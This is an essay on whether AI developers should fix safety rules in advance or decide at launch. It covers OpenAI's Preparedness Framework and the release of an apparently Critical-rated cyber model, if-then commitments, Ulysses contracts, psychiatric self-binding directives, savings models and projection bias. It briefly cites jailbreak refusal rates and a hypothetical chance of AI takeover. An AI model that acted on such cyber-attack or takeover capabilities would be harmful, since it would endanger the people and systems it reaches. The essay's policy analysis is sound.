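# Deciding Safety Rules Before the Pressure Starts: Launch Pressure, Racing and the Case for Precommitment in AI

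## The argument for deciding in advance

Precommitment means deciding now what one will do later, so that one's later self or later managers are less free to choose otherwise. The alternative is discretion, which leaves the choice to whoever is in charge at the time, with the information available then. Choosing between the two has become a practical question in artificial intelligence because a few companies, called frontier AI developers, build the most capable general-purpose models and largely decide for themselves when those models are safe to release. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three have published rules for what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and wrote the first version before they had such a model.

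OpenAI has both set such a rule in advance and faced it under launch pressure. In December 2023 it published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. The company promised to release only models that scored "medium" or below after accounting for safeguards, and to continue developing only those at "high" or below. The promise delayed no product at the time, because OpenAI made it "well before" any model came near the top grades, as the company later put it in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September 2026 OpenAI had a model called Astra almost ready to release. During testing, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack, and OpenAI had placed it at the Critical level for cybersecurity, a first for one of its models. In *Path to Astra*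 (2026), OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of the work for several weeks to strengthen its protections, and that it now judged them sufficient. It released the model two days later, with a *Safety overview* (2026) of the remaining risks.

This sequence does not show that the September judgment was the worse one. By then OpenAI knew things nobody could have known in 2023. For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests (attempts to get a model past its restrictions), while its predecessor refused 59 percent. OpenAI also had a nearly finished product, and rivals were working on theirs. The release did not clearly break the original promise, which depended on a model's score after safeguards, and OpenAI had already replaced that wording in April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk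 of severe harm. The company's leadership decides at the time what counts as sufficient, after an internal advisory group makes a recommendation.

### Four premises

Anyone who would rather trust a rule from 2023 than a judgment from 2026 has to believe four things:

1. Judgment at decision time will be worse than judgment now.
2. People can foresee this.
3. A rule written earlier, with less information, will still do better than the later judgment.
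4. The rule will hold when the time comes.

Judging "worse" has to mean that the later decision-makers will weigh the evidence in a way they would themselves reject, either today or after things have calmed down. People who change their minds because they learned something new are not judging worse. If the later managers simply disagree with the earlier ones, there is no obvious reason why the earlier decision should stand.

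The claim about foresight is separate from the claim about bad judgment, though the two are easy to confuse. A company can be right that launches distort its decisions and still guess wrong about how. It might guard against haste in the final week when the real problem is that its staff have been reading test results a little too generously for six months.

The comparison between an early rule and a late judgment probably matters most. A biased reading of good evidence may still be better than a sober guess made three years before the evidence existed. The next section gives a formal answer to how much bias would make the early rule the better choice, and discusses the example of Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast.

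A rule set in advance may not hold. OpenAI rewrote its original rule after sixteen months, and in August 2026, with Astra approaching release, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another rewrite was under way. A rewrite can be justified, since a company that finds a mistake in its rule should fix it. But whoever can fix a rule can also loosen it, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which has happened.

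It helps to consider the premises separately because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all four. A laboratory finding that deadlines make people careless, for example, supports the claim that judgment will be worse but not the other three.

### What the rules look like

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, the tests it will use, and the safeguards it must have in place if it finds them. Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in South Korea that year to set their own risk thresholds.

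Most frameworks are built on if-then commitments. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before continuing work or release. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, works through one example. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and few of those want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone who asked. So the developer picks a "tripwire", a level of capability at which the safeguards are required. In Karnofsky's version, a model trips it if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. That person is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months,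 but no deep expertise.

The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice out of it. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get at them. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. These duties don't apply to a model below the tripwire.

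Karnofsky's tripwire is what other writers call a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the commitment takes effect. Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached it, since that would mean having amateurs build real weapons. Developers use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology, and leave a buffer by acting when a model comes close to the threshold. Somebody must still decide whether a given score counts as close when the model is finished and ready to launch, so an if-then commitment narrows discretion at launch without removing it.

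### What its advocates actually argued

The founding texts mostly give a different reason for setting AI safety rules in advance than the one often cited, which is that companies will stop thinking clearly under pressure.

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the original public case for deciding in advance. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR asked developers to specify what level of capability their current protections could handle, and when going further would be too dangerous. It gave three reasons: people who disagree about how near the danger is can agree on a conditional rule, developers learn which protections to build first, and the world gets practice for later regulation. METR did not list impaired judgment as a reason, and came closest to it when it asked that policy changes not happen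 "in a rushed or opaque way".

Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, argued along the same lines. His strongest reason for acting early is that dangerous abilities might appear quickly, while the safeguards against them take years to build. This is a good argument for deciding in advance, but it doesn't depend on managers making poor decisions under stress. He also doubted that the rule would hold by itself, because in the long run a voluntary promise would not keep companies from pursuing a big enough commercial prize. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written as Anthropic loosened its own policy, he attributed the bad-judgment argument to other people, who fear that companies "will do the wrong thing when it comes down to it". He called the worry fair up to a point, but added that his own aims had never depended on the commitments being ironclad. One reader of the post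 objected that a company has not made a commitment if it can change it at any time.

William Saunders wrote *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) after resigning from OpenAI, where he had worked for three years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most things a human can.) He wanted principles he could follow "even when I'm biased, subtly influenced by the people around me" or misinformed, because picking the action that looks best fails when one's own thinking has gone wrong. A discussion of OpenAI's draft framework prompted this. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether one couldn't imagine wanting to deploy a Critical-risk system. The executive was asking for discretion. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment instead, and he credits OpenAI with making it.

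Saunders ended up with eight principles. Two are to seek the broadest legitimate authority for high-risk decisions and to impose serious risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Four are for developers in a race, who should write down the conditions under which they would stop, keep checking how close the rival really is, weigh how bad the rival's victory would be, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. The remaining two are to keep power away from people nobody can hold to account, and to notice when one can no longer live up to the other seven. The corrupting influences he describes are money, power, colleagues and years of invested effort, and he makes no claim about deadlines or fatigue. He thinks people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers.

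His essay also shows how hard it is to write a good rule early. Saunders had suggested that benefits should outweigh harms by about ten to one. A reader posed a hypothetical in which an American project carries an 8 percent chance of an AI takeover and a more careless Chinese project carries a 50 percent chance. The tenfold margin would stop the American project, even though it is the safer of the two. Saunders conceded that he did not endorse the margin for probabilities like these, and moved to a vaguer standard of high confidence in doing net good after allowing for one's own bias.

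*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the most direct statement about timing. It distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given size may be. American aviation regulators, for example, want failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. One of the paper's five arguments for risk thresholds is that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable "in hindsight", once they have seen the estimate, and that criteria set in advance prevent this. This is a version of the claim about bad judgment, but the cause is motive, since the company would want a particular answer just as much under no time pressure. The paper also warns that a firm limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Since risk estimates for AI are also very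 unreliable, it recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does make the comparison with a rocket launch in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He wanted several groups each to have a veto over risky deployments, and thought this would have prevented the fatal launch of the space shuttle Challenger. His point was about who should be able to block a deployment, rather than when to set the rules. The four-premise argument is therefore largely a reconstruction. Its parts appear in the literature, but none of these writers offers evidence that people make worse decisions as a release date approaches.

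### Three things called pressure

The word "pressure" covers at least three different problems, and a rule that helps with one may do nothing for another.

The kind of distortion most people picture is momentary. A team that is tired, excited or frightened, and short of time, makes a choice it would not make in a calm week. Psychologists call a state of strong arousal, stress or desire "hot", as opposed to "cold". Because hot states pass, a reasonable check is whether the same people would disown the decision a week later, with no new evidence. If they would, a delay might do as much good as a rule.

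A safety standard can erode gradually even when everyone is calm, because each small step looks reasonable to the people taking it. A week's rest doesn't help, since a calm person compares today's standard with last month's and finds them nearly the same. A fixed record of the original standard could help, if it is kept by someone with no power to change it. A rule set in advance can also erode through a series of sensible amendments.

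A developer can have an incentive to race even when it is making no mistake. In Saunders's definition of racing, Alice does something that is bad for everyone else, and justifies it by saying that it improves her chance of beating Bob and that the world will be better off if she wins. Alice may be rested, well informed and correct. In that case, a rule that binds only her gives Bob the lead without correcting any error. METR saw this problem in 2023 and suggested an exception. A developer that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had exhausted other remedies, might continue if it told its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky proposed a similar "escape clause". Neither exception removes the incentive to race. That would take something that binds Bob too. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company measures its own risk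 against what it expects competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Outsiders will often find it hard to tell a hot state, a race incentive and erosion apart. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the new version left room to release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had no such model then and would not suspect that it had one for another sixteen months, so a hot state in launch week explains very little of the change. The mention of a rival suggests a race incentive. But erosion would also look like a standard that relaxes as products approach it, and by OpenAI's own account its models were approaching the High threshold for biology by June 2025, two months after the change.

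The categories can also mix, because people in a real race can make ordinary mistakes. Saunders warns against racing one's own shadow, which means speeding up because a rival seems close without having checked. A rule requiring that check could catch the mistake without requiring anyone to drop out of the race.

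## Binding oneself, and what it costs in information

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it anyway. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore any pleas to free him until they are past the Sirens' shore. Writers on law, medicine and economics now call it a "Ulysses contract" when people ask others in advance to override what they will want later.

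The social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He later described the book's title essay as an attempt to characterize self-binding and illustrate it from human and animal behavior. The philosopher Bruno Verbeek (2007) restates the definition: a person commits herself by doing something now that leaves her fewer options later. Elster recommends fewer options rather than more willpower because he thinks people always choose what they prefer at the time. Once Ulysses prefers the Sirens to going home, no earlier resolution will stop him, so he needs the rope. By this definition, a safety framework that its own company can rewrite removes no options. It may still make some of them more expensive or more embarrassing, which is a weaker but still useful kind of binding.

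The economist Thomas Schelling came to the subject through everyday struggles such as staying awake, stage fright and spending binges. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, he confined the problem to cases where someone's preferences at the moment of action differ from those he had beforehand. If the person could decide early, he would choose differently from "what he knows will be his choice" later. By using the word "knows", Schelling assumes that people can foresee their lapses, which is the second of the four premises behind deciding in advance.

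Schelling's remedies in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* differ in how well they allow for surprises. A man who expects to drink can give his car keys to a friend or throw them into the darkness. The friend can still return the keys if somebody needs to go to a hospital.

### Which Ulysses to trust

In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Both versions of him are their captain and give orders, and the fact that one spoke first does not settle which to trust.

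Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, described smokers and dieters as behaving like two people in a contest for control. The "straight" one is often in charge most of the time, but the wayward one needs only occasional control to spoil the plan. This is why a rule against a rare lapse can be worth having, especially when the lapse is hard to undo. But the description doesn't show that the straight one is right, since it would fit someone who is timid all year and brave for one afternoon just as well.

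There are better reasons to side with the earlier Ulysses. He has a reliable warning about what the song does to people, and the song gives him no evidence that the warning was false. He also expects to agree with his earlier order once the ship is out of earshot. The arrangement is short and has a clear end. Above all, the crew can't hear the song, so it can't influence the people enforcing the order. Managers who must enforce a safety rule on their own product launch are exposed to the pressure the rule guards against. Elster came to doubt that the story fits groups, where the people who write a rule may mainly be binding others.

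But the wax can also block useful information. Homer's Sirens promise their listeners knowledge, and if Ulysses did learn something important at the mast, he would have no way to tell his crew, who would keep rowing.

### Self-binding in psychiatry

The closest real practice is psychiatry's self-binding directive, in which a person with a severe, episodic mental illness instructs clinicians to treat her during a future crisis even if she refuses at the time. These directives suit bipolar disorder because episodes tend to recur and people usually regain the capacity to make treatment decisions between them.

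In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analyzed a survey of people on the mailing list of the British charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77 percent favored self-binding directives. They then studied the written reasons of 565 people, of whom 82 percent were in favor, 7 percent ambivalent and 12 percent opposed. Among the supporters, 89 percent said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Most described a distinct switch rather than a gradual slide. Of the 565, 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health at least once, and about a third had been detained.

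This is good evidence that some people expect to judge badly and want others to overrule them when they do, but weaker evidence of how common that wish is. The response rate, counting carers as well as patients, was 5.61 percent. The question began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have influenced the answers. Few respondents can have used a legally enforceable directive, because hardly any country has a law that provides for one.

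Opponents objected for two different reasons. Forty percent held that their thinking during an episode is valid. One wrote that mania made them happy and productive, and that psychiatrists saw only destruction in it. Others accepted that illness impairs judgment but still didn't want the directive. One of these preferred clinicians to treat the symptoms in front of them, "not some guess made the previous year". That patient could reject the directive because a doctor present during the episode would know more about it than anyone could have known when the directive was written.

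The later self may also be fully competent. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on brain-computer interfaces, considers a volunteer who agrees before surgery to have her implant removed later, but wants to keep it after living with it. The paper argues that a change of preference does not by itself show diminished autonomy, and that if she still has the capacity to decide, her later wish ordinarily deserves substantial weight. She now knows what living with the implant is like, which she could only guess at before the surgery.

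Dutch law tries to separate this case from a manic refusal by checking competence. Its first provisions for directives (Staatsblad, 2006) took effect in 2008, and a broader law on compulsory care replaced them in 2020. A person aged 16 or over writes the directive with her clinician, and an independent doctor confirms that she has capacity. She must state when treatment should start, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, explain that the current law generally respects a competent patient's refusal of care, unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others. The directive therefore has authority mainly when she can't weigh the decision herself. There is no equivalent test by which an independent examiner could certify that a company's board has lost its capacity to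 decide about a launch.

Few people have used the Dutch scheme. In its *Verslag van bevindingen met het instrument Zelfbinding*, the Dutch health inspectorate (Inspectie voor de Gezondheidszorg) counted 18 directives and one court authorization based on a directive after the scheme's first year. The inspectorate reported great satisfaction among the nine patients and six psychiatrists who answered its questionnaires. But when it checked the documents, four directives seemed to be the work of the clinician instead of the patient. In two cases, a psychiatrist had certified the patient as competent although the symptoms the directive was meant for already seemed to be present.

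*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with seven patients who had directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert, held when take-up was still very low. Interviewees valued the chance to start treatment before the patient became dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory care, but they also described trouble recognizing when a directive should apply. One patient's directive allowed for some excitement, and she found it hard to say where normal excitement ended and hypomania, a milder form of mania, began. In another case, a patient's sister warned the clinic that the patient was getting ill. Staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

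Delay was also a problem, because a crisis can develop in days but authorization to act on a directive can take over four weeks, according to the three-country comparison *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. The Dutch government has proposed a shorter procedure in a draft bill. The bill would also allow temporary compulsory care before a judge decides, according to its explanatory memorandum, the *Memorie van toelichting*. The government opened a public consultation on the bill in March 2025, according to Stemgever's *Consultatiereactie* (2025), a response from an alliance of patient advocates.

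These studies cover what people think of directives and do not compare the health of patients with and without one. Van Melle and colleagues also warn that people who chose a directive, or helped write one, were likely to approve of them. Nauta and Meynen report no fall in coercive care since the 2020 law, but that figure covers the whole law and is weak evidence about directives, which are rare.

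One patient told the interviewers that she learned more with every episode and could then write a more detailed directive. A company facing a new level of danger, as OpenAI was with Astra, has hardly any earlier episodes to learn from.

### How much freedom to leave

The economics paper *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies the same choice with a mathematical model. A person has a fixed sum, *y*, to divide between spending now, *c*, and saving for later, *k*. How much she needs the money now depends on a number θ, which she learns only when she has to choose. A high θ might mean that she is ill and has bills to pay.

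Before she learns θ, she judges any plan by the average value of

θU(*c*) + W(*k*),

where U and W measure how much she values spending now and later. When the time comes she is tempted, and she maximizes

θU(*c*) + βW(*k*)

instead, with β above 0 and no greater than 1. At β = 1 there is no temptation. A lower β means that she gives the future less weight than she had planned to. She makes no factual mistake in either case. Economists call such a reversal time inconsistency, and it can happen without any error.

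Her earlier self can only restrict her later choice by removing options, for instance by locking money away. If outsiders could verify θ, she could sign a contract that fixed her spending for every possible need, and temptation would do no harm. But only she observes θ, so any option that would help her in a real emergency is also open to her when she is merely tempted.

Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. A tempted person with need θ makes the same choice as her calm self would make with the larger need θ/β. As long as somebody could really have a need that large, her demand is at least plausible. Once θ/β exceeds the largest possible need, nothing could justify what she wants, and her earlier self gives up no useful flexibility by ruling it out. The best minimum is somewhat stricter than that. In the usual case it takes effect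 at a cutoff, θₚ, that satisfies

θₚ/β = the average of θ among cases at or above θₚ.

As an illustration, suppose θ is spread evenly between 0 and 2. With mild temptation, β = 0.8, the formula gives a cutoff of 1.33. She chooses freely when θ is below the cutoff, and the minimum restricts her in the remaining third of cases. With stronger temptation, β = 0.5, the cutoff falls to 0.67 and the minimum restricts her in two thirds of cases.

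A simple minimum is the best rule only if F(θ) + (1 − β)θ*f*(θ) increases with θ all the way up to the cutoff, where F(θ) is the share of cases with a need of θ or less and *f*(θ) is the density at θ. Amador and colleagues show that many common distributions of needs meet this condition, and that a more complicated scheme does better when a distribution does not.

Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the original paper's propositions, including the general one about minimum savings. They showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", where the saver must throw away some money to be allowed to spend more now. This can apply even to the people with the greatest need. A company could similarly allow exceptions to a safety rule but make them harder to get, say by requiring a public explanation and a month's delay. Managers with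 a strong reason would accept these conditions, and those who were only impatient might not.

The mathematics also fits a country whose citizens want to limit a government that values public spending more than they do. Halac and Yared, who extend this work to governments, point out that a fiscal constitution can't prescribe a policy for every contingency. Government spending is a closer match to AI than household savings are, because the people who write the rule are not the people who must follow it. It also shows that a steady difference in aims is enough to argue for a limit, even if nobody is in a hot state.

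On this account, a sensible safety rule would forbid what no plausible circumstances could justify and leave the rest to judgment. It would be stricter where the temptation is stronger and looser where circumstances vary more. An if-then commitment goes further by making the decision depend on test results, which outsiders can at least partly check. It works better the more closely those results track the danger.

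### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let θ now stand for the net value of releasing an AI model, its benefits minus its harms, and suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10. A perfect decision-maker would release the model whenever θ is above zero and would gain 2.5 units on average. The losses below are shortfalls from that average.

Under discretion, a manager sees θ exactly, but pressure makes her too keen by an amount *b*. She releases whenever θ > −*b*. She goes wrong only when θ lies between −*b* and 0, and each mistake costs the size of θ. Her expected loss is

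(1/20) ∫₀ᵇ *x* d*x* = *b*²/40.

Under a rule written in advance, the decision depends on a proxy, such as a test score, equal to θ + ε. The error ε is equally likely to fall anywhere from −*w* to *w*, where *w* is at most 10, and the company releases the model when the score is positive. If the true value is *x* units from zero, on either side, and *x* is less than *w*, the score has the wrong sign with probability (*w* − *x*)/2*w*. The expected loss is

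2 × (1/20) ∫₀ʷ *x*(*w* − *x*)/2*w* d*x* = *w*²/120.

The rule is better when *w*²/120 is less than *b*²/40, that is, when *w* is below about 1.73*b*. So the range of the test's error can be quite a bit wider than the manager's bias, and the rule will still do better than she does. If *b* and *w* are equal, the test is wrong half as often as she is, and its mistakes are smaller on average.

| How the company decides | Expected loss |
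|---|---|
| Manager with bias *b* = 4 | 0.40 |
| Test with error *w* = 4 | 0.13 |
| Test with error *w* = 8 | 0.53 |
| Manager, but no release if the *w* = 8 test scores below −4 | 0.27 |
| Never release | 2.50 |

A flat ban does far worse than the biased manager, because it discards all the evidence along with her bias. With the poor test, the best rule is to let the manager decide unless the score is bad enough to stop her. This is close to the savings result, in which a floor rules out the worst choices and leaves the others open. With the accurate test, her judgment adds nothing, and the company might as well follow the score.

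The example assumes that withholding a model worth 3 units is as bad as releasing one that does 3 units of net harm. Many people would disagree. All the manager's mistakes are harmful releases, but half of the test's mistakes hold back a good model. If a unit of harm counts three times as much as a unit of lost benefit, her expected loss rises to 1.20 and the poor test's to 1.07, so even the poor test becomes the better choice.

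It also assumes that the company measures the proxy honestly, with errors equally likely in either direction, though people who want to launch may find ways to improve the score. And it favors the manager by assuming that they know the true value of release exactly, when real managers also have to judge from uncertain evidence.

For an actual AI release, *w* could be large, since the tests are indirect and a threshold set in 2023 may address the wrong danger by 2026. Developers can learn something about *w* by comparing old test results with what the models later did. The bias *b* is harder to estimate in advance, because the people writing the rule must predict how they will judge under pressure they do not yet feel.

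## Why people misjudge their own future state

To write a rule of the right strength, people have to predict how badly they will want to break it, and they often underestimate this. In what psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap, people in a calm state fail to predict how they will feel and choose in a state of strong emotion or desire, and vice versa. After a huge dinner, people say they will skip breakfast, and when they are very hungry, they order more than they can eat.

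In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) measured the gap by offering a free snack, to be delivered a week later, to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees could choose fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. The experimenters told each person at which of these two times the snack would arrive.

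| State when choosing | Expected state when the snack arrives | Chose an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% |
| Full | Full | 26% |

The employees only partly anticipated how hunger would change their choices. Among those who had just eaten, 56 percent chose junk food for an afternoon when they would be hungry, compared with 26 percent for the hour after lunch. But if 78 percent of hungry people want junk food, their choices should have shifted by 52 points, not 30. Hungry employees choosing for a time when they would be full also adjusted too little, by a similar amount.

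### A formula for the error

In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) argue that this pattern is general. People usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Projection bias is their name for expecting one's future tastes to be closer to today's than they will be. In its simplest form,

predicted utility = (1 − α) · u(*c*, future state) + α · u(*c*, present state),

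where *c* is what the person will consume, u is how much she gets out of it, and α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 0 she predicts correctly, and at α = 1 she assumes that her tastes will not change at all.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to someone when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, while an apple is worth 7 either way. She has just had lunch and is choosing a snack for tomorrow afternoon, when she will be hungry. If α, the weight she gives her current state, is 0.5, she predicts that the bar will be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. So she orders the apple, but the next day she is hungry and wants the bar.

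People seem to make the same error when they spend their own money. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang studied mail orders for cold-weather items. If a cold day makes people overrate how much they will want a warm coat, they should return more of the coats they order on cold days. The study found a small effect of this kind, with the probability of a return about 4 percent higher when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower. Busse and colleagues analyzed more than 40 million vehicle sales in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015). They found that the weather on the day of purchase strongly affected whether people bought convertibles or four-wheel-drive cars, even though they would drive them in all seasons. Projection bias would explain this, but a simpler explanation is that sunshine draws buyers' attention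 to a convertible's roof.

### Overrating one's self-control

People can also foresee a temptation and still overestimate their ability to resist it. Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009) called this restraint bias and argued that it does harm, because people who trust their self-control expose themselves to more temptation and then give in more often.

National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb to temptation* describes the four studies behind this finding. In the first, 72 students memorized strings of numbers for either two or twenty minutes. Those tired by the longer task thought they had less control over mental fatigue, and planned to leave less of their exam revision to the last week. In the second, 79 people entering or leaving a cafeteria chose a snack. If they brought it back uneaten a week later, they could keep it and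 receive four euros. Those who had just eaten chose snacks they liked more. So did people with more faith in their self-control, who were also less likely to bring the snack back.

The third study is the most informative, because the experimenters changed what people believed about their own self-control. They gave 53 smokers a fake test and told them, at random, that they had high or low self-control. The smokers then watched the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* and could win money by not lighting up. They could win more by keeping a cigarette closer, such as in the hand instead of on the desk. Smokers who believed they had high self-control took the harder challenges and were three times as likely to smoke. Finally, the team interviewed 55 people who had given up smoking three weeks earlier. The most confident did less to avoid temptation, and more of them had relapsed four months later.

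Each group had only about 26 smokers, so "three times as likely" may reflect a difference of a handful of people. The interviews also can't rule out that the people who kept cigarettes at home cared less about quitting. The four studies seem to have no published replications, successful or failed. Psychologists have had trouble replicating a related effect called ego depletion, in which using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reports that 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. That result doesn't directly test restraint bias, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on small self-control experiments.

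### Weak rules and rash promises

If these findings hold more widely, they are a problem for precommitment, because the people who most need a rule will tend to be the least aware that they need one.

The invented launch example from the previous section shows how this can go wrong. A calm manager values a release at θ, its true worth. Under pressure she will value it at θ + *b*. If she has projection bias, her forecast of her later valuation is

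(1 − α)(θ + *b*) + αθ = θ + (1 − α)*b*,

so she sees only part of the bias coming. With *b* = 4 and α = 0.5, she expects a bias of 2. She then works out that leaving the decision to her later self will cost 2²/40 = 0.10 units, when the real cost is 0.40. Suppose someone offers her a rule that relies on a test with error *w* = 5, which would cost 0.21. She turns it down as too crude, although it would have cut her losses by nearly half.

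The same mistake can also lead people to promise too much. In the 2000 version of their paper, Loewenstein and colleagues point out that addicts with projection bias will make unrealistic attempts to quit on days when their craving is low. A strict promise looks easy to someone who can't feel how hard it will be to keep, so she will see little point in asking anyone else to enforce it. A company in this position might publish a demanding limit but keep the power to change it.

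People who misjudge their future state may be able to correct for it by looking at their past behavior. Loewenstein and colleagues assume in their model that people never notice their own bias, but they mention in passing that someone could know about it in general and still get each case wrong. A shopper may know that she buys too much when she is hungry and still do it every week. She can look at her old receipts and decide to eat before shopping, even if she can't accurately imagine being hungry. Managers could similarly study how their earlier launch decisions turned out, which would probably tell them more than asking themselves how they expect to feel.

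Consulting people who are in the hot state, or have just left it, might also help. Nordgren's team expected them to have a more realistic view of their self-control, according to a release from the Kellogg School of Management, where he worked. But the hungry employees in Amsterdam chose too much junk food for times when they would be full, so a rule written during a crisis could err in the other direction.

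### Misprediction or disagreement

A week after the first choice, Read and van Leeuwen returned to the Amsterdam offices with the snacks and let everyone choose again. Depending on the group, between 62 and 82 percent of the people who had picked fruit now took something unhealthy, and hardly anyone switched the other way.

Hunger alone can't explain this. Some of the employees were hungry both times and could have predicted what they would want from how they already felt, yet most of those who had chosen fruit also changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The employees knew the desire well, but were willing to demand restraint only of their future selves. Ulysses isn't an example of an empathy gap either, because he knew what he would want when he had himself tied up.

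Someone who mispredicts what she will want later will write a safety rule of the wrong strength. If she predicts it correctly but disagrees with it, she can get the strength right, but she then has to explain why her present wishes should take priority. Demanding sacrifices is also easier for her than for her later self, who will have to make them. Managers who write rules for a product that doesn't exist yet are in the same position.

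In *Challenging the Intrapersonal Empathy Gap*, Uhl (2011) tried to separate mispredicting a later choice from disagreeing with it. He objected that the second choice in the earlier experiments came as a surprise. In one, by Sayette and colleagues, smokers named the payment they would want for delaying a cigarette at a later session, when they would be craving one. Those who had named their price without a craving raised it more at the later session than those who had named it while craving. Misprediction could explain this, but some of the smokers without a craving may have known they would ask for more later and hoped to hold themselves to the lower price. The experiment gave them no way to do so.

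Uhl invited 170 students in Jena, Germany, to collect their pay on a later morning between 6 and 9 o'clock. The pay fell from €16.90 in the earliest of twelve time slots to €8.10 in the last. Each student chose a slot twice, a week apart, once between 5:30 and 6 a.m., when they were presumably sleepy (the hot state), and once in mid-morning (the cold state). Uhl assigned half of them to each order. Before making their first choice, students learned when the second session would be and decided which of the two choices would have an 80 percent chance of counting.

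Of the 65 students who began in the cold (rested) state and finished the experiment, 34 favored their first choice, as someone who distrusted her sleepy self would. The other 31 mostly left the decision to their sleepy selves, and their trust was justified, since their average slot was 2.77 when they were rested and 2.80 when they were sleepy. Students who began in the hot (sleepy) state had less foresight. The 19 who favored their later choice moved from an average slot of 2.37 when sleepy to 1.84 when rested. Uhl concludes that calm people may see their later wishes more clearly than the empathy gap suggests, and that people in the hot state are the ones who fail to look ahead.

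If he is right, that supports writing rules in calm periods, but the evidence is thin. The shift among the 19 students only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test (p = 0.0445), and 41 percent of the group that began at dawn dropped out. In every group, at least half the students took the earliest and best-paid slot whatever state they were in, so there was little room for a gap to show. People may also know what 5:30 in the morning feels like without knowing what they will want at the end of a two-year project.

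### Who asks to be bound, and whether it helps

If people foresee their lapses well, those who sign up for commitment devices should be those who need them, and the devices should work. Until 2026 the best-known evidence on this was *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002) by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In one of its studies, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three documents. People with evenly spaced deadlines reportedly made an average of 136 corrections, compared with 71 for people with a single final deadline. People who set their own deadlines fell in between. Many readers took this to mean that people know they need to bind themselves but don't do it tightly enough.

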